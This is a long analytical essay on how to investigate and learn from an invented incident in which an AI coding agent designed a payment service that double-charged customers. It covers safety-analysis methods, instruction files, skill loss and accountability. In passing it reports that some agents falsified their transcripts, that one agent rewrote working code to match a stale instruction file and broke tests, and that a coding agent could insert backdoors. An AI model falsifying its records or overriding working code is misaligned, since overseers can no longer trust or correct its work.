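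Ezell and colleagues describe an agent's own errors by dividing its work into observation, understanding, decision-making and action, and looking for visible flaws in each. In their example, an agent adding payments to a website might overlook an existing part of the program, misunderstand what a subscription is, choose a riskier way to collect card details, or leave out error handling. In the payment incident, the agent might have overlooked a shared function for creating identifiers, or treated a late response as proof that no payment had happened. These are hypotheses to check against the transcript and reruns.

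Leveson's premise about good intentions is harder to apply to AI agents, since some agents METR investigated had falsified their transcripts. Investigators would then ask under what conditions the agent usually makes this choice, rather than why the choice made sense. This question is narrower, but answering it is often enough to prevent the next fault.

The original question also keeps an investigation going. Leveson cites the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who thought investigations often end with an operator because it is hard to trace causes back "through" a human. Investigators could stop at an AI just as easily. "The model hallucinated" explains as little as "the pilot made an error". They may also pass over the AI and stop at the reviewer, who is the nearest person.

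### What HFACS and FRAM would add

Other methods would raise somewhat different questions. HFACS (Human Factors Analysis and Classification System) sorts the causes of aviation accidents into four levels: unsafe acts, the preconditions for them, unsafe supervision, and organizational influences. In the payment incident, an investigator using HFACS would ask whether the engineer's approval was a slip, a poor decision or a violation of a rule, whether the engineer was tired, and whether a supervisor had scheduled too much work.

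Questions about supervision and the organization work just as well when an AI did the design, because they concern the people in charge of it. *Improving Aviation Safety Analysis* (2025) defines HFACS as a framework for classifying human errors, and several of its lower categories assume a human mind or body. A violation in the usual sense requires someone who knew a rule and chose to break it, and fatigue and complacency are human states. An investigator who forced the agent into these categories would have to invent a state of mind for it.

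FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method), developed by the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, avoids this problem. Its users describe the functions a system performs, what each one needs and produces, and how their ordinary variations can combine into an accident. They would ask how long the database usually takes, how often payments had already come close to 5 seconds, and how engineers normally review a large change. Investigators can ask these questions without assuming a mind, although they usually learn how work is normally done by talking to the people who do it. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) criticizes Hollnagel's wider approach to safety and puts "model" in quotation marks when discussing FRAM.

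Most work that applies such methods to AI analyzes accidents that might happen. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) uses STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), the hazard-prediction counterpart of CAST, on an imaginary AI agent that monitors chats for bomb threats. It also mentions an earlier STPA analysis of a coding agent that might insert backdoors into a company's software. PSAS, MIT's group for this kind of work, lists CAST studies from 2024 and 2025 on a helicopter, laboratory data in a clinic, and sailors' welfare during a ship's overhaul. None of these analyses examines a failure in software that an AI designed, so the analysis of the payment company has no real precedent.

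### What changes when an AI replaces the author

Suppose the payment company had used the same kind of review and tests for years, when people wrote its code. Managers might then expect the agent to take the author's place without changing anything else. Human-factors researchers use the term "substitution myth" for the belief that a machine can take over a person's task while the rest of the work stays the same. In October 2026, John Allspaw described the myth as an oversimplified view of the value AI will bring, which people often accept before they introduce the technology.

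Writing code by hand was also a safety control, but the company didn't recognize it as one and so didn't notice that using an agent removed it. A person who writes a retry loop has to think, at least briefly, about what happens if the first attempt succeeded, though they may still get it wrong. When an agent writes the loop, no person thinks about the problem until the review, which used to be the second check.

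*Common reverberations of introducing AI* (Allspaw, November 2026) describes what happens after AI is introduced, using a "pattern of reverberations" from the researchers David Woods and Sidney Dekker. A new technology brings new abilities, which raise expectations, and new complications, which its designers did not anticipate. People find workarounds for the complications, but eventually a situation comes up that the workarounds don't cover. Because everything had seemed to run smoothly from a distance, people looking back call the failure human error.

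Allspaw constructed a hypothetical example to see whether the pattern could plausibly fit code generation. Developers start to get whole functions from short prompts. The code is harder to review than code they wrote themselves, and some of it misuses other software in subtle ways or handles errors wrongly. They develop private rules that the organization never hears about, such as always rewriting the agent's error handling. As the amount of code grows, they begin to skim it because managers already count on the extra output. Then a fault that appears only under live load gets through, and people far from the work conclude, "The developer should have caught that in code review."

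The resemblance to the payment incident is obvious, but both stories are invented, so neither is evidence that such incidents are common. The pattern is also loose enough to fit many accidents in hindsight, but it makes predictions that a company can check. If it applies, the investigator should find that review time per hundred lines fell as the agents' output rose, and that engineers have unwritten rules about agents. For example, two colleagues might always rewrite an agent's retry code but never have told the engineer who approved the payment service. The company would then have had the knowledge it needed, but no way of passing it on. If review times held steady and nobody had private rules, the investigator should look for another explanation.

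### How much of the designer's knowledge CAST needs

Investigators can do much of this without a designer, which suggests that the missing mental model may matter less than it seems. They derive the constraint from the loss, and they don't need to interview a designer to know that customers should pay once. No controller in STAMP needs a complete picture of the system either. Beckett (2026) writes in *AI for Production Engineering* that, under STPA, correctness lies in the live control loop instead of the finished product, and that people on incident calls hold the process model. Leveson used the official report to analyse the Moerdijk explosion, which happened at a plant that engineers had designed in 1996.

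But her analysis has gaps where she needed those engineers. The report didn't explain why the automatic control system gave operators so little help during start-up, or why it had no emergency stop. Leveson notes that the investigators could have asked the designers about their decisions if they had approached the accident as a control problem. Where she lacked information, she lists the questions the investigators should have asked.

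The objection to investigating without a designer is that investigators can't tell which constraints the design was meant to enforce. The code is the same whether the duplicate check in the payment service was meant to catch retries or only customers who click "Pay" twice. If it was meant for retries, the company had a control, but the position of the identifier defeated it. If it was meant only for double clicks, no part of the service was meant to make retries safe, and other dangers may also have been left without a control.

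This uncertainty does little to hinder the investigation of the double charges, because investigators can decide which part should enforce the constraint from now on without knowing what the check was for. If the records show that nobody ever assigned that job to any part, that is a useful finding about how the company commissions software.

The objection is stronger for constraints that no incident has violated yet. Suppose the company raises the timeout from 5 to 60 seconds to reduce payment retries. The short timeout may also have limited how many connections the service held open. If 200 payments arrive each second and the database stops answering, about 1,000 can be waiting at once with a 5-second limit, and 12,000 with a 60-second limit. That could bring down the whole service. A designer might have warned about this, but investigators who start from double charges have no reason to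 look for it.

Investigators therefore need a record of each constraint, the assumptions behind it and the part of the system that enforces it, but not a full mental model of the system. An STPA hazard analysis done before release would supply much of this. If an accident still happened, investigators could check whether the analysts had missed the scenario, whether they had identified it but added no effective control, or whether the system had changed after the analysis. A coding agent could draft the analysis, but people would have to check it.

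Kroll and colleagues point out that makers of physical systems often keep a design history file of safety decisions, while software teams record every code change automatically but note the reasons haphazardly, if at all. Few software companies have anything like a design history file, though Kroll and colleagues think software would be easier to trace completely than many other products.

A list of constraints covers only the dangers that somebody thought of. The hazard analysts at Moerdijk shared the belief that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst, so such a list would probably not have included a constraint against heating the two together. But if they had written the belief down as an assumption, somebody could have tested it again when the catalyst changed.

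## What people and organizations learn from the incident

The payment company now knows which line caused the double charges and why its review missed that line, but it still has to act on what it knows. Organizational learning means that experience changes how an organization works, and that the change lasts after the people involved have left.

An incident can change what people understand, what procedures require and what the system does. Engineers might learn that a late response doesn't mean the payment failed. A new procedure might require every payment specification to explain how the service prevents double charges. Engineers might also change the service to create the identifier before the first attempt. One change doesn't guarantee the others, because an engineer can fix the code without telling anyone why, and a team can understand the danger but leave the faulty service running.

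In the 1970s, the organizational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön distinguished single-loop from double-loop learning. In single-loop learning, people correct an error but keep the goals and assumptions behind their work. In double-loop learning, they question those as well. At the payment company, moving the identifier out of the loop and adding a test for it are both single-loop learning. It becomes double-loop learning if managers also ask why they count an approval as a check when the engineer had time to read only a fifth of the code, and then change what they measure. Most faults don't justify so much effort, but it makes sense when similar faults keep turning up in different services.

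### What reading a postmortem changes

Surfing Complexity's *Two thought experiments* retells a scenario from John Allspaw. A company has four engineering teams, and someone from Team A was involved in an incident. Teams A, B and C can read a good write-up of it, but Team D can't, and nobody may tell its members the details. The question is whether Team D is now at a disadvantage.

In Allspaw's version of the scenario, the incident involves the "Norway problem", in which some programs read the country code NO in a settings file as "false". An engineer who has read about this would recognize it immediately and might become more suspicious of other values that programs convert without warning.

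The write-up changes no code or procedures, so any disadvantage Team D has must come from what its members don't understand. This argument relies on intuition, but a company could test it by giving the payment postmortem to half its teams and, a month later, asking all of them to find a related fault, such as a refund that goes out twice. If the teams that read it did no better, the postmortem probably hadn't taught them much.

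The answer also changes if coding agents write most of the code. Team D's engineers might still be worse at reviewing and diagnosing it, but all four teams' agents would write the same code as before. An agent can use a postmortem only if somebody puts the document, or a rule based on it, where the agent will read it.

Hochstein imagines an AI troubleshooting tool that receives no history except a company's incident write-ups. He suggests writing reports as if for such a tool, with as much detail as possible about how responders diagnosed and repaired the failure. He thinks human readers would learn more from these reports too.

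### Where a lesson goes when an AI does the designing

A programmer whose code has charged 1,200 customers twice will probably remember it when writing the next retry loop. *PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents retain such lessons. The study used three agents, all running on the model Qwen3.6, and tasks on which each had written working code with a security flaw. When the agents saw the failed security tests, they repaired the flaw in 85.7 per cent of cases. But in later sessions they introduced the same type of flaw almost as often as agents that had never seen the earlier failure (26.7 against 27.5 per cent of runs).

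The company therefore has to store the lesson somewhere outside the session.

| Where the lesson goes | What it can prevent | How the company can lose it | How to check that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file that agents read in every session | The same error in new code | The file goes out of date, or an agent ignores the rule | Give agents a similar task with and without the rule |
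| Specification | The error in anything built from that specification | The next service has a different specification | Run the design task with and without the requirement |
| Test | The return of the error in this service | Somebody weakens the test, or nobody copies it to other services | Run it on the old, faulty version, where it should fail |
| Check on every new design | The error in services that don't exist yet | Teams get exemptions, or the check is too narrow | Submit a design with the fault planted in it |
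| Training of later models | The error at every company that uses the model | The company switches models, or later training undoes the effect | Give the new model the task without the rule |

### Whether agents follow instruction files

Instruction files, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, are the easiest of these to change, and they affect what agents write. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, used one to tell Claude Code to start every function with a particular comment. In the standard version of the test, 67.7 per cent of functions had the comment, compared with none when there was no file. The length of the file made no detectable difference, but agents tended to follow the rule less often as they wrote more functions in a session.

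The models in that study date from early 2026, but a later study, *Harness-IF* (2026), found that agents still failed to take a required action in 23.8 per cent of cases and broke prohibitions or limits in 20.8 per cent. Those failure rates may be acceptable for a rule about comments, but a company shouldn't rely on an instruction alone to stop double charges.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* that agents given these files followed the instructions well but did not solve significantly more tasks, while costs rose by over 20 per cent. They recommend using the files only for requirements that an agent couldn't find elsewhere, such as a project's own conventions. A rule about payment identifiers is one such requirement.

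Guo and colleagues found flaws in fewer runs when they gave agents more specific security advice, although the agents had no earlier failure to learn from. Giving agents all 218 principles from a published list had no clear effect, with flaws in 24.2 per cent of runs. A relevant principle rewritten for the type of code at hand reduced the rate to 16.7 per cent. Advice written for the exact task reduced it to 6.9 per cent, but its author had to know about the flaw in advance.

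For the payment company, the rule "Handle payments safely" is probably too general, and "Create the identifier before the loop in the payment service" is too narrow to help with refunds. A better rule would be "When code retries an action that changes something outside the program, every attempt must carry the same identifier."

Agents don't reliably write such rules themselves. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, no agent recorded its repair unless asked. When asked, they wrote notes in 28 of 36 cases, and 13 of those notes were tied to the functions or fields of the original task. The notes reduced the rate of flaws on variants of the same problem from 36.7 to about 14 per cent, but had no clear effect on different problems with the same type of flaw. An engineer should therefore write the rule, or at least edit the agent's version.

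### How stored lessons go wrong

A rule can remain in an instruction file after the code has changed. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small projects in which the file specified one convention and the existing code used another. Agents followed the file in 90.1 per cent of their choices. Claude Code reported the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. In a quarter of its 80 runs, OpenAI's Codex CLI changed working code to fit the outdated file, which broke the original tests in 17 cases.

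Adding one sentence that told agents to follow the existing code when it disagreed with the documentation largely solved the problem. Agents then followed the code in 91.4 per cent of their choices, and all the tests passed.

An instruction to give priority to existing code could cancel a lesson from an incident. Suppose a payment company adds a rule against creating a new identifier for each retry, but three older services still do so. An agent following the instruction might copy the old fault. Xu and Wu distinguish rules, which agents should follow, from descriptions of the code, which agents should check. The company could label its lessons as rules, but repairing the older services as well would be safer.

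It is also difficult to know whether a rule prevents errors. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) tracked nine types of error after adding rules against them and found no recurrences in 74 later opportunities. Those opportunities came from only about ten sessions, because the paper counted a session once for each type of error. An error that normally appears in a quarter of sessions would be absent from eight sessions in a row about one time in ten. It would be surprising if all nine had disappeared by luck, but they may have been rare to begin with, and the study had no comparison group to rule that out.

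Replaying the original task is a better test of whether a fix works. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, recorded 118 agent failures in a repository of personal documents and scripts, then replayed the tasks behind five of them with and without the fixes. The main model completed four of the five tasks. In three of those, the failure never occurred, even without the fix. In the fourth, the original failure was forgetting to update some numbers in the documentation, and the fix was an automatic check. The model repeated the mistake in all three runs without the check and in neither of the two completed runs with it.

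The experiment was small, and it tested the removal of a written rule for only one of the three failures that did not recur. But all 30 sessions took only ten minutes and cost about $3.55. The payment company could replay its design task whenever it adopts a new model, and remove rules that no longer make a difference. Otherwise the rules accumulate, as they did in Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's repository, where they grew from 4,921 to 17,366 words in 18 days. McMillan's results suggest that length alone may not reduce compliance, but someone has to keep the rules up to date.

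Tests and automatic checks work even if an agent doesn't follow a rule, but they catch only what somebody thought to check. Each time Hassanzadeh Aliabadi added a check for one kind of outdated documentation, another kind appeared within nine days. Tests written by the agents themselves are even less reliable. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents add features to software in stages, when a stage ended with the agent's own test passing, the hidden tests for the new feature also passed only 52.7 per cent of the time. If an agent writes the test for double charges, an engineer should confirm that the original service fails it.

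Before any release of a new service, the company could run an automated test that slows down the database and counts the charges. This would catch the fault even if the new code looks nothing like the old.

Training a later model on the lesson could help every company that uses the model, but the payment company has the least control over this. It can report the fault to the provider and see how the new model behaves, but it usually can't find out whether its report influenced the training.

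### Who writes the postmortem

People also learn by writing a postmortem. Palcuie used to ask less experienced engineers who had taken part in an incident to write it up, so they would learn how the parts of the system fit together.

Hochstein (2026) argues in *I am dreading our LLM-written incident report future* against having a language model write incident reports. People often think they understand something until they try to explain it in writing. If a model writes the explanation, nobody has to face the gaps in their understanding or check carefully whether the explanation fits the evidence. The report may describe nonexistent connections between systems or leave out ones that mattered. A model also won't talk to the people involved. Hochstein doesn't object to using one to collect the material.

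He thinks a bad report is more dangerous than bad code or a bad diagnosis because people can see whether code works and whether a diagnosis helps end the incident, but a report has no obvious test. The contrast is weaker than he suggests, since agents in Clark and colleagues' experiments often repaired failures they had misdiagnosed. This makes the report more important, because it may be the last chance to notice that a repair worked for the wrong reason.

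Hochstein gives no measurements. Some alternatives to an AI-written report are also poor, since a tired engineer may copy an old template, or nobody may write anything. Only a few people write each postmortem, so most of the company has to learn by reading it. A clear draft from a model could serve those readers better than a confusing one from a colleague.

His argument is strongest for systems like the payment service. Nobody had a mental model of it before the incident, so the engineer who investigates may be the first person to form one. If an AI writes the explanation and the engineer approves it after a quick read, the company repeats the process that let the fault through.

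Palcuie's team has Claude draft postmortems and people complete them. Palcuie gives Claude the messages and meeting transcript from an incident, along with a postmortem template. Claude is good at the tedious parts, such as assembling a timeline, but tends to settle on one root cause. It also lacks background on the system, such as why nobody tested a backup database. The team therefore tells Claude to insert a "todo" for a human wherever it is unsure, and treats a postmortem as official only when people have resolved every todo.

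Having the model mark doubtful claims is sensible, but it catches only the errors that the model marks. Claude had repeatedly given Palcuie the same wrong explanation for a lost cache, and might not have marked it as doubtful. Reviewers should therefore check every causal claim in a draft, marked or not. An engineer could also write the explanation without help, use it to predict something new, such as what the payment service does when the bank's response never arrives, and test that prediction on a copy of the system.

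### Losing the skill of diagnosis

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described a similar problem in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to human operators, who must also take over when the automation can't handle a situation. That situation is probably unusual, so the operators need more skill than normal, but they have had less practice because the automation was doing the routine work.

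Bainbridge argued that knowledge of how a process behaves develops only through use and feedback, and that people find it harder to recall if they rarely need it. They also need to know what the process is currently doing, so manual operators would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for it. She noted a concern that automated plants were relying on skills their operators had learned by running plants manually, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

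Several people applied her argument to software incidents in 2026. Great Circle (2026) describes an engineer who has left routine troubleshooting to AI and starts a difficult incident with a mental model of the system that may be six months out of date. Kalache (2026), in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, predicts that most incidents will become shorter while complex ones take much longer to resolve. A company could check this by tracking its hardest incidents separately, since the average resolution time for all incidents could fall even if the hardest ones took longer.

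Palcuie adds that engineers who get woken at night have a strong reason to fix the underlying problem. If an AI handles the alert, they lose some of that motivation as well as the practice.

The problem is worse when an AI also designed the system, because engineers who used to learn about a service by writing it and later by repairing it may now do neither.

The best evidence of skill loss comes from other professions. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a study of colonoscopies, in which doctors look for growths that could become cancerous. After hospitals introduced AI assistance, doctors found such growths in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without AI, down from 28.4 per cent. The study was observational, so differences between patients could explain some of the drop. The paper also cites evidence that airline pilots who rely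 on automation retain their manual control skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. Diagnosing software also depends on thinking skills, so engineers who rely on AI may lose some of their ability to do it.

Gan and Gan also modelled an organization that decides how much practice to pay for. In one example, the organization with the best automatic checker catches 99.3 per cent of errors while the checker works, compared with 86.8 per cent for the one with the weakest. But the organization with the best checker stops paying for routine practice, and when the checker first fails, that organization catches only 21.5 per cent of errors, compared with 75 per cent for the other. These numbers come from the model's assumptions, but they show how a company could make a reasonable decision every year and still end up badly prepared.

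These skills may matter less for routine diagnosis as AI improves, just as few programmers now need to write machine code. But AI services fail too, and Palcuie's team has to repair Claude when Claude itself is unavailable. Even when the AI is working, somebody has to judge its explanation.

### Drills and system walkthroughs

Bainbridge suggested a remedy: operators could practice by taking hands-on control for a short period in each shift or, failing that, by using a simulator. She thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

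The law requires practice in some industries. Gan and Gan note that an American airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. Reactor operators must work a minimum number of shifts every quarter and pass an annual operating test.

Software teams have similar exercises but are seldom legally required to use them. In a system walkthrough, an engineer explains to colleagues how a service works and how it could fail. In a drill, the team responds to an invented or deliberately caused failure. Great Circle recommends regularly doing one or the other in weekly team meetings. It cites Google's "Wheel of Misfortune", a disaster role-play that can fit into the last ten minutes of a meeting. Firefighters prepare in a similar way by visiting buildings in their district before there is a fire.

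The evidence for practice is much better in medicine than in software. Gan and Gan cite research in which simulation with deliberate practice taught particular clinical skills better than traditional training. Great Circle bases its advice on practitioners' experience and offers no measurements. Kalache recommends realistic simulations of outages, but his employer partners with a company that provides them. Drills probably help engineers diagnose failures, but it is unclear how much they help or for how long.

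Ten minutes a week also adds up to only about eight hours over 50 weeks, less than it would take to read the payment service once, so a team has to choose which services to study. Those that handle money or have never failed are good candidates.

The rerun experiment could supply material for drills. In the invented example, 18 of the 50 new payment services charged customers twice. Trainers could give one of those 18 to engineers who hadn't read the postmortem, slow down its database and measure how long the engineers took to find the fault. Some groups could work without AI, and others could receive a confident but wrong diagnosis from an AI. If groups that had done a walkthrough of the original service found the fault faster, the company would have some evidence that walkthroughs work.

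A drill should also involve people who know different parts of the system, since they would have to combine that knowledge in a real incident. Hochstein can recall very little guidance on how to prepare for this.

Trainers can plant only faults they know about, so drills can't prepare engineers for every incident. Bainbridge recognized this limit and recommended teaching general strategies instead of fixed responses. The payment team would therefore practise tracing one payment through the whole system and comparing its attempts, so that they can also find faults unlike the one in the retry loop.

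## Who answers for the failure

After the payment incident, the company owes 1,200 customers money, and a manager will probably ask whether to discipline the engineer who approved the code. People might call both matters accountability, but they depend on different facts. Having an AI as the designer makes some of those facts much harder to find than others.

### Four senses of accountability

Someone accountable for a failure may have to explain it, may deserve blame, may owe compensation, or may have a duty to fix what went wrong.

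| Sense | Who is accountable in the payment incident | What an investigator has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Giving an account | The engineer for the approval, management for the deadline, nobody for the position of the identifier | Why each choice made sense at the time |
| Deserving blame | Disputed | What each person knew, could have found out and could have changed |
| Owing compensation | The company | Who paid twice, and how much |
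| Having a duty to fix | Whoever runs the service | What causes the double charges, and what a repair might break |

The company can refund the customers immediately without knowing why the agent wrote the code that way, and it can assign the repair to an engineer who had no part in the original work. Explaining the failure and assigning blame are harder. A coding agent can produce an explanation of its design, but it can't lose its job or reputation if the explanation is false, and it has no money to compensate anyone.

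### Blameless review and just culture

In a blameless review, the company agrees not to punish honest errors, and in return the people involved describe what they did, saw and assumed. John Allspaw, then at the online marketplace Etsy, explained in 2012 that engineers who expect punishment leave out details, so managers know less about how the work happens and the same failure becomes more likely.

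Allspaw drew on Sidney Dekker, who wrote a book about just culture, an arrangement in which people can report errors without fear and still answer for them. Many organizations try to create one by forgiving honest mistakes and punishing recklessness. Dekker objects that somebody has to decide which is which, and that person usually knows how badly things turned out and often has power over the person they are judging. He prefers to ask who was hurt, what they need, and who is obliged to meet that need. Someone who made an error can meet part of the obligation by giving an honest account and helping with the repair.

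Both practices assume that the person who acted can explain the action. In the payment incident, the engineer can explain the approval, but nobody can explain in the same way why the identifier is where it is. Promising not to punish the agent won't produce that explanation, because fear of dismissal isn't the reason it's missing.

The reviewers therefore hear a candid account of the approval and none of the design, and the meeting can easily turn into a review of the engineer. An hour spent on one person's two hours of reading will feel like blame, whatever the company calls it. The person running the meeting could reduce this problem by starting with the agent's transcript and the results of rerunning the design task. They should also ask managers why the deadline made sense to them, since a blameless review that covers only engineers excuses everyone above them.

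### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody can be held responsible for what some machines do. He started from the usual rule that the operator is responsible for a machine that works as specified and the manufacturer for one that doesn't. If someone burns down their house with an ordinary candle, they are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The operating manual gives the operator control by describing what the machine will do.

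Machines that learn don't fit this rule, according to an argument with four steps:

1. It is just to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control to act differently.
2. The manufacturer of a learning machine can't predict or control what it does in a particular situation, because its behaviour depends partly on what it learned after leaving the factory.
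3. The operator can't predict or control it either.
4. It is therefore unjust to hold anyone responsible for what the machine does in that situation.

One of Matthias's examples is an elevator system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually be as short as possible, but it couldn't have predicted this wait. Matthias thought society could not realistically give up such machines, so it would have to address the gap through morality and law.

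The payment service doesn't learn, and its code stays the same after release. Matthias considered conventional programs the easy case, because programmers control every detail and can answer for every error. But he also discussed genetic programming, in which an evolutionary search writes the program, and described "machine-generated code that gets between the programmer and his product". A coding agent has a similar effect. Nobody could fully predict how the agent would design the payment service, but anyone at the company can read the resulting code.

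The first premise is ambiguous about what people must know to be responsible. Nobody at the company knew that the payment service could charge customers twice, but someone could have found out by running one test with a slow database. Responsibility can't require actual knowledge, because people could then avoid it by never checking anything. If it requires only that they could reasonably have known, the second premise is false for the payment service. The gap is more plausible for a large system that agents change faster than anyone could read it.

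Another objection is that running a system nobody understands is a choice, and people can answer for that choice even if they knew nothing about identifiers. Managers at the payment company knew the service would handle money, and they set the deadline.

Matthias partly anticipated this in his notes. He accepted that an elevator manufacturer might be responsible for selling such a system without a proper warning, but added that no safe alternative might have existed. He also rejected having a human expert check every decision, because people build these machines for situations where no expert is available. Neither reply applies to the payment company, because people wrote payment services for decades without AI, and the company had an engineer who could have read the whole service given eight more hours.

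A defender of the gap could answer that the managers are then responsible for taking a risk, but not for the double charges. Suppose also that AI-designed payment services make billing errors less often than human-designed ones. Running one might then be the careful choice, and its rare failures would harm people without anyone being at fault.

That seems right, but harm without fault is not new. Matthias himself describes a technician on Earth who loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss. The payment company should be judged on whether the risk was reasonable, and an investigator can collect evidence about that, such as how often similar services failed and what a proper review would have cost.

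The argument also rests on whether any one person had enough knowledge and control, but companies often divide these among many people. The engineer knew how little of the code they had read, and management controlled the deadline. If a company separates knowledge from control so that nobody has both, it can reasonably be asked to answer for that as an organization.

Matthias mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, but knowledge and control matter much more for blame than for compensation. For example, a company can owe a refund for an error that nobody could have prevented.

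### The moral crumple zone

People often find someone to blame even when nobody meets the conditions for blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that blame for the failures of automated systems tends to fall on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control. The operator protects the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

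One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank. That tank stayed full, so they thought there was too much water and shut off pumps supplying more. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. It came out later that the plant's filters had been causing trouble for some time and that managers had ignored it.

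Elish also examines the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, which killed 228 people after ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot handed control to confused pilots. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails to cope, the software has still met its standard, so the failure can only be the pilot's. An approval rule can have the same effect. If a company counts every approved change as checked, the process has worked once an engineer approves the change, and any remaining fault must be the engineer's.

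The engineer in the payment incident largely fits this description. They had time to read only a fifth of the code, and version control records their name next to the change but not who set the deadline.

If most engineers would have missed the fault in a two-hour review, this one doesn't deserve blame for missing it. But the engineer could have written "I have read 600 of 3,000 lines" next to the approval. Whether they should answer for leaving this out depends on what they expected to happen if they admitted it, so the investigator should ask both the engineer and their manager about that.

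Elish thinks moral crumple zones are most likely to form immediately after a highly publicized accident. Her counterexample is the Therac-25 radiation machine, whose overdoses became public nearly two years after the first one, when investigators had already blamed the manufacturer. This suggests a latent fault that takes weeks to trace may be less likely to produce a scapegoat than a database deleted in nine seconds. That may be true of press coverage, but inside a company anyone can find out within a minute who approved a change, long before the investigation ends.

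### The dismissal at an Indian start-up

In February 2026, an anonymous Reddit user wrote that an Indian start-up had dismissed a colleague over AI-generated code. The press articles quote this post, which is the original report, but do not interview the developer or name the company.

NDTV's *Techie 'Promptly Fired' After AI-Generated Code Causes Production Issue* quotes the post at length. The developer had no internship experience, so his manager gave him generous deadlines at first, but they became tighter until he needed AI to meet them. At 11 one night, the team got a message that something had broken in the live system, and they spent the whole next day finding and fixing the fault. The fault was in changes he had generated with the coding tool Cursor. His manager had reviewed them with an AI and then added them to the company's code. It was the developer's second bug in the live system,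 and the company promptly dismissed him.

According to other details of the post reported by LatestLY, its author had sat through entire meetings about having the lowest Cursor usage in the company, despite never missing a deadline. The post also said the dismissed developer had started to understand code in "chunks", so he knew what a function did but not how it worked.

The incident became more dramatic as others retold it. The colleague wrote that "something broke in production", while NDTV's summary describes a major system failure. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI-Generated Code Causes Production Failure and Employee Firing at Indian Startup*, classes the incident as a disruption of critical infrastructure, apparently meaning the start-up's production system.

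If the post is accurate, the responsibility-gap argument doesn't fit this case well. The developer knew he didn't fully understand the code he was submitting. The manager had the power to change the deadline and knew that an AI had done the review. Both could have acted differently, and the manager had more control.

Several commenters called the developer a scapegoat, and the idea of a moral crumple zone explains why the dismissal seems unfair. He shared the decision with someone more powerful but seems to have taken all the blame. However, the only account comes from a sympathetic colleague, and the company may have had other reasons for dismissing him.

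The dismissal also made it harder to learn from the failure. The developer was the person most likely to remember what he had asked Cursor to do and which parts of the code he had understood. His colleagues now have a good reason to hide how much of their own code they don't understand, and blameless review tries to prevent that kind of hiding.

### What a signature is worth

Companies often respond to such failures by requiring a more senior engineer to approve the work. In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president at Amazon, had written in a briefing note that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change.

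Amazon denied to Fortune that these engineers need a senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). In its own statement, Amazon also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. Roytburg, citing CNBC, adds that Treadwell planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site.

The accounts could be compatible if Amazon proposed the rule and then dropped it, or if the friction took some other form. The public evidence doesn't settle the matter. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* nevertheless states that Amazon introduced the extra senior reviews. It recommends requiring senior review of AI-assisted changes that affect revenue, legal compliance or customers, and this advice doesn't depend on what Amazon did.

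A signature is evidence that code is sound only if the signer would probably have refused faulty code. Suppose that 10 out of every 100 AI-designed services contain a fault as serious as the one in the payment service, and that signers approve all 90 sound ones. If signers catch 10 per cent of the faulty services, the share of faulty services falls only from 10 per cent before review to 9.1 per cent among those approved. If they catch 85 per cent, it falls to 1.6 per cent. The signatures look identical in both cases, so a company has to measure what share of faults its signers catch, for example by planting some.

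Senior engineers may catch more faults, but they are scarce. One engineer can read only about four services of this size in a working week, so a senior engineer who has to sign off ten will probably skim them or have an AI review them, as the start-up's manager did.

A signer who can't predict what a system will do can't honestly promise that it works. The signature can still identify who had the authority to refuse the change and who will organize the repair if it fails, but this is useful only if the authority is real. Elish notes that American aviation rules make the pilot in command both directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority on its operation. An engineer who can't refuse a change without missing a deadline lacks that authority but is still held responsible.

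A company could make signatures more informative by asking signers to record which parts they read and to predict how the system will behave in a few difficult situations. Before the payment service went live, for example, the engineer might have predicted that the service would charge a customer once if the database took six seconds to respond. A quick test would have shown two charges. An engineer who couldn't make any prediction would have had a good reason not to sign.

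### Product liability and disclosure in the EU

Courts can order a company to pay compensation without deciding who deserves blame. Under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. The directive covers products that go on the market or into service from 9 December 2026.

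Software counts as a product, except for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Anyone who has a product designed, or who develops one for their own use, also counts as a manufacturer. A company therefore can't escape liability by pointing out that an AI designed the product.

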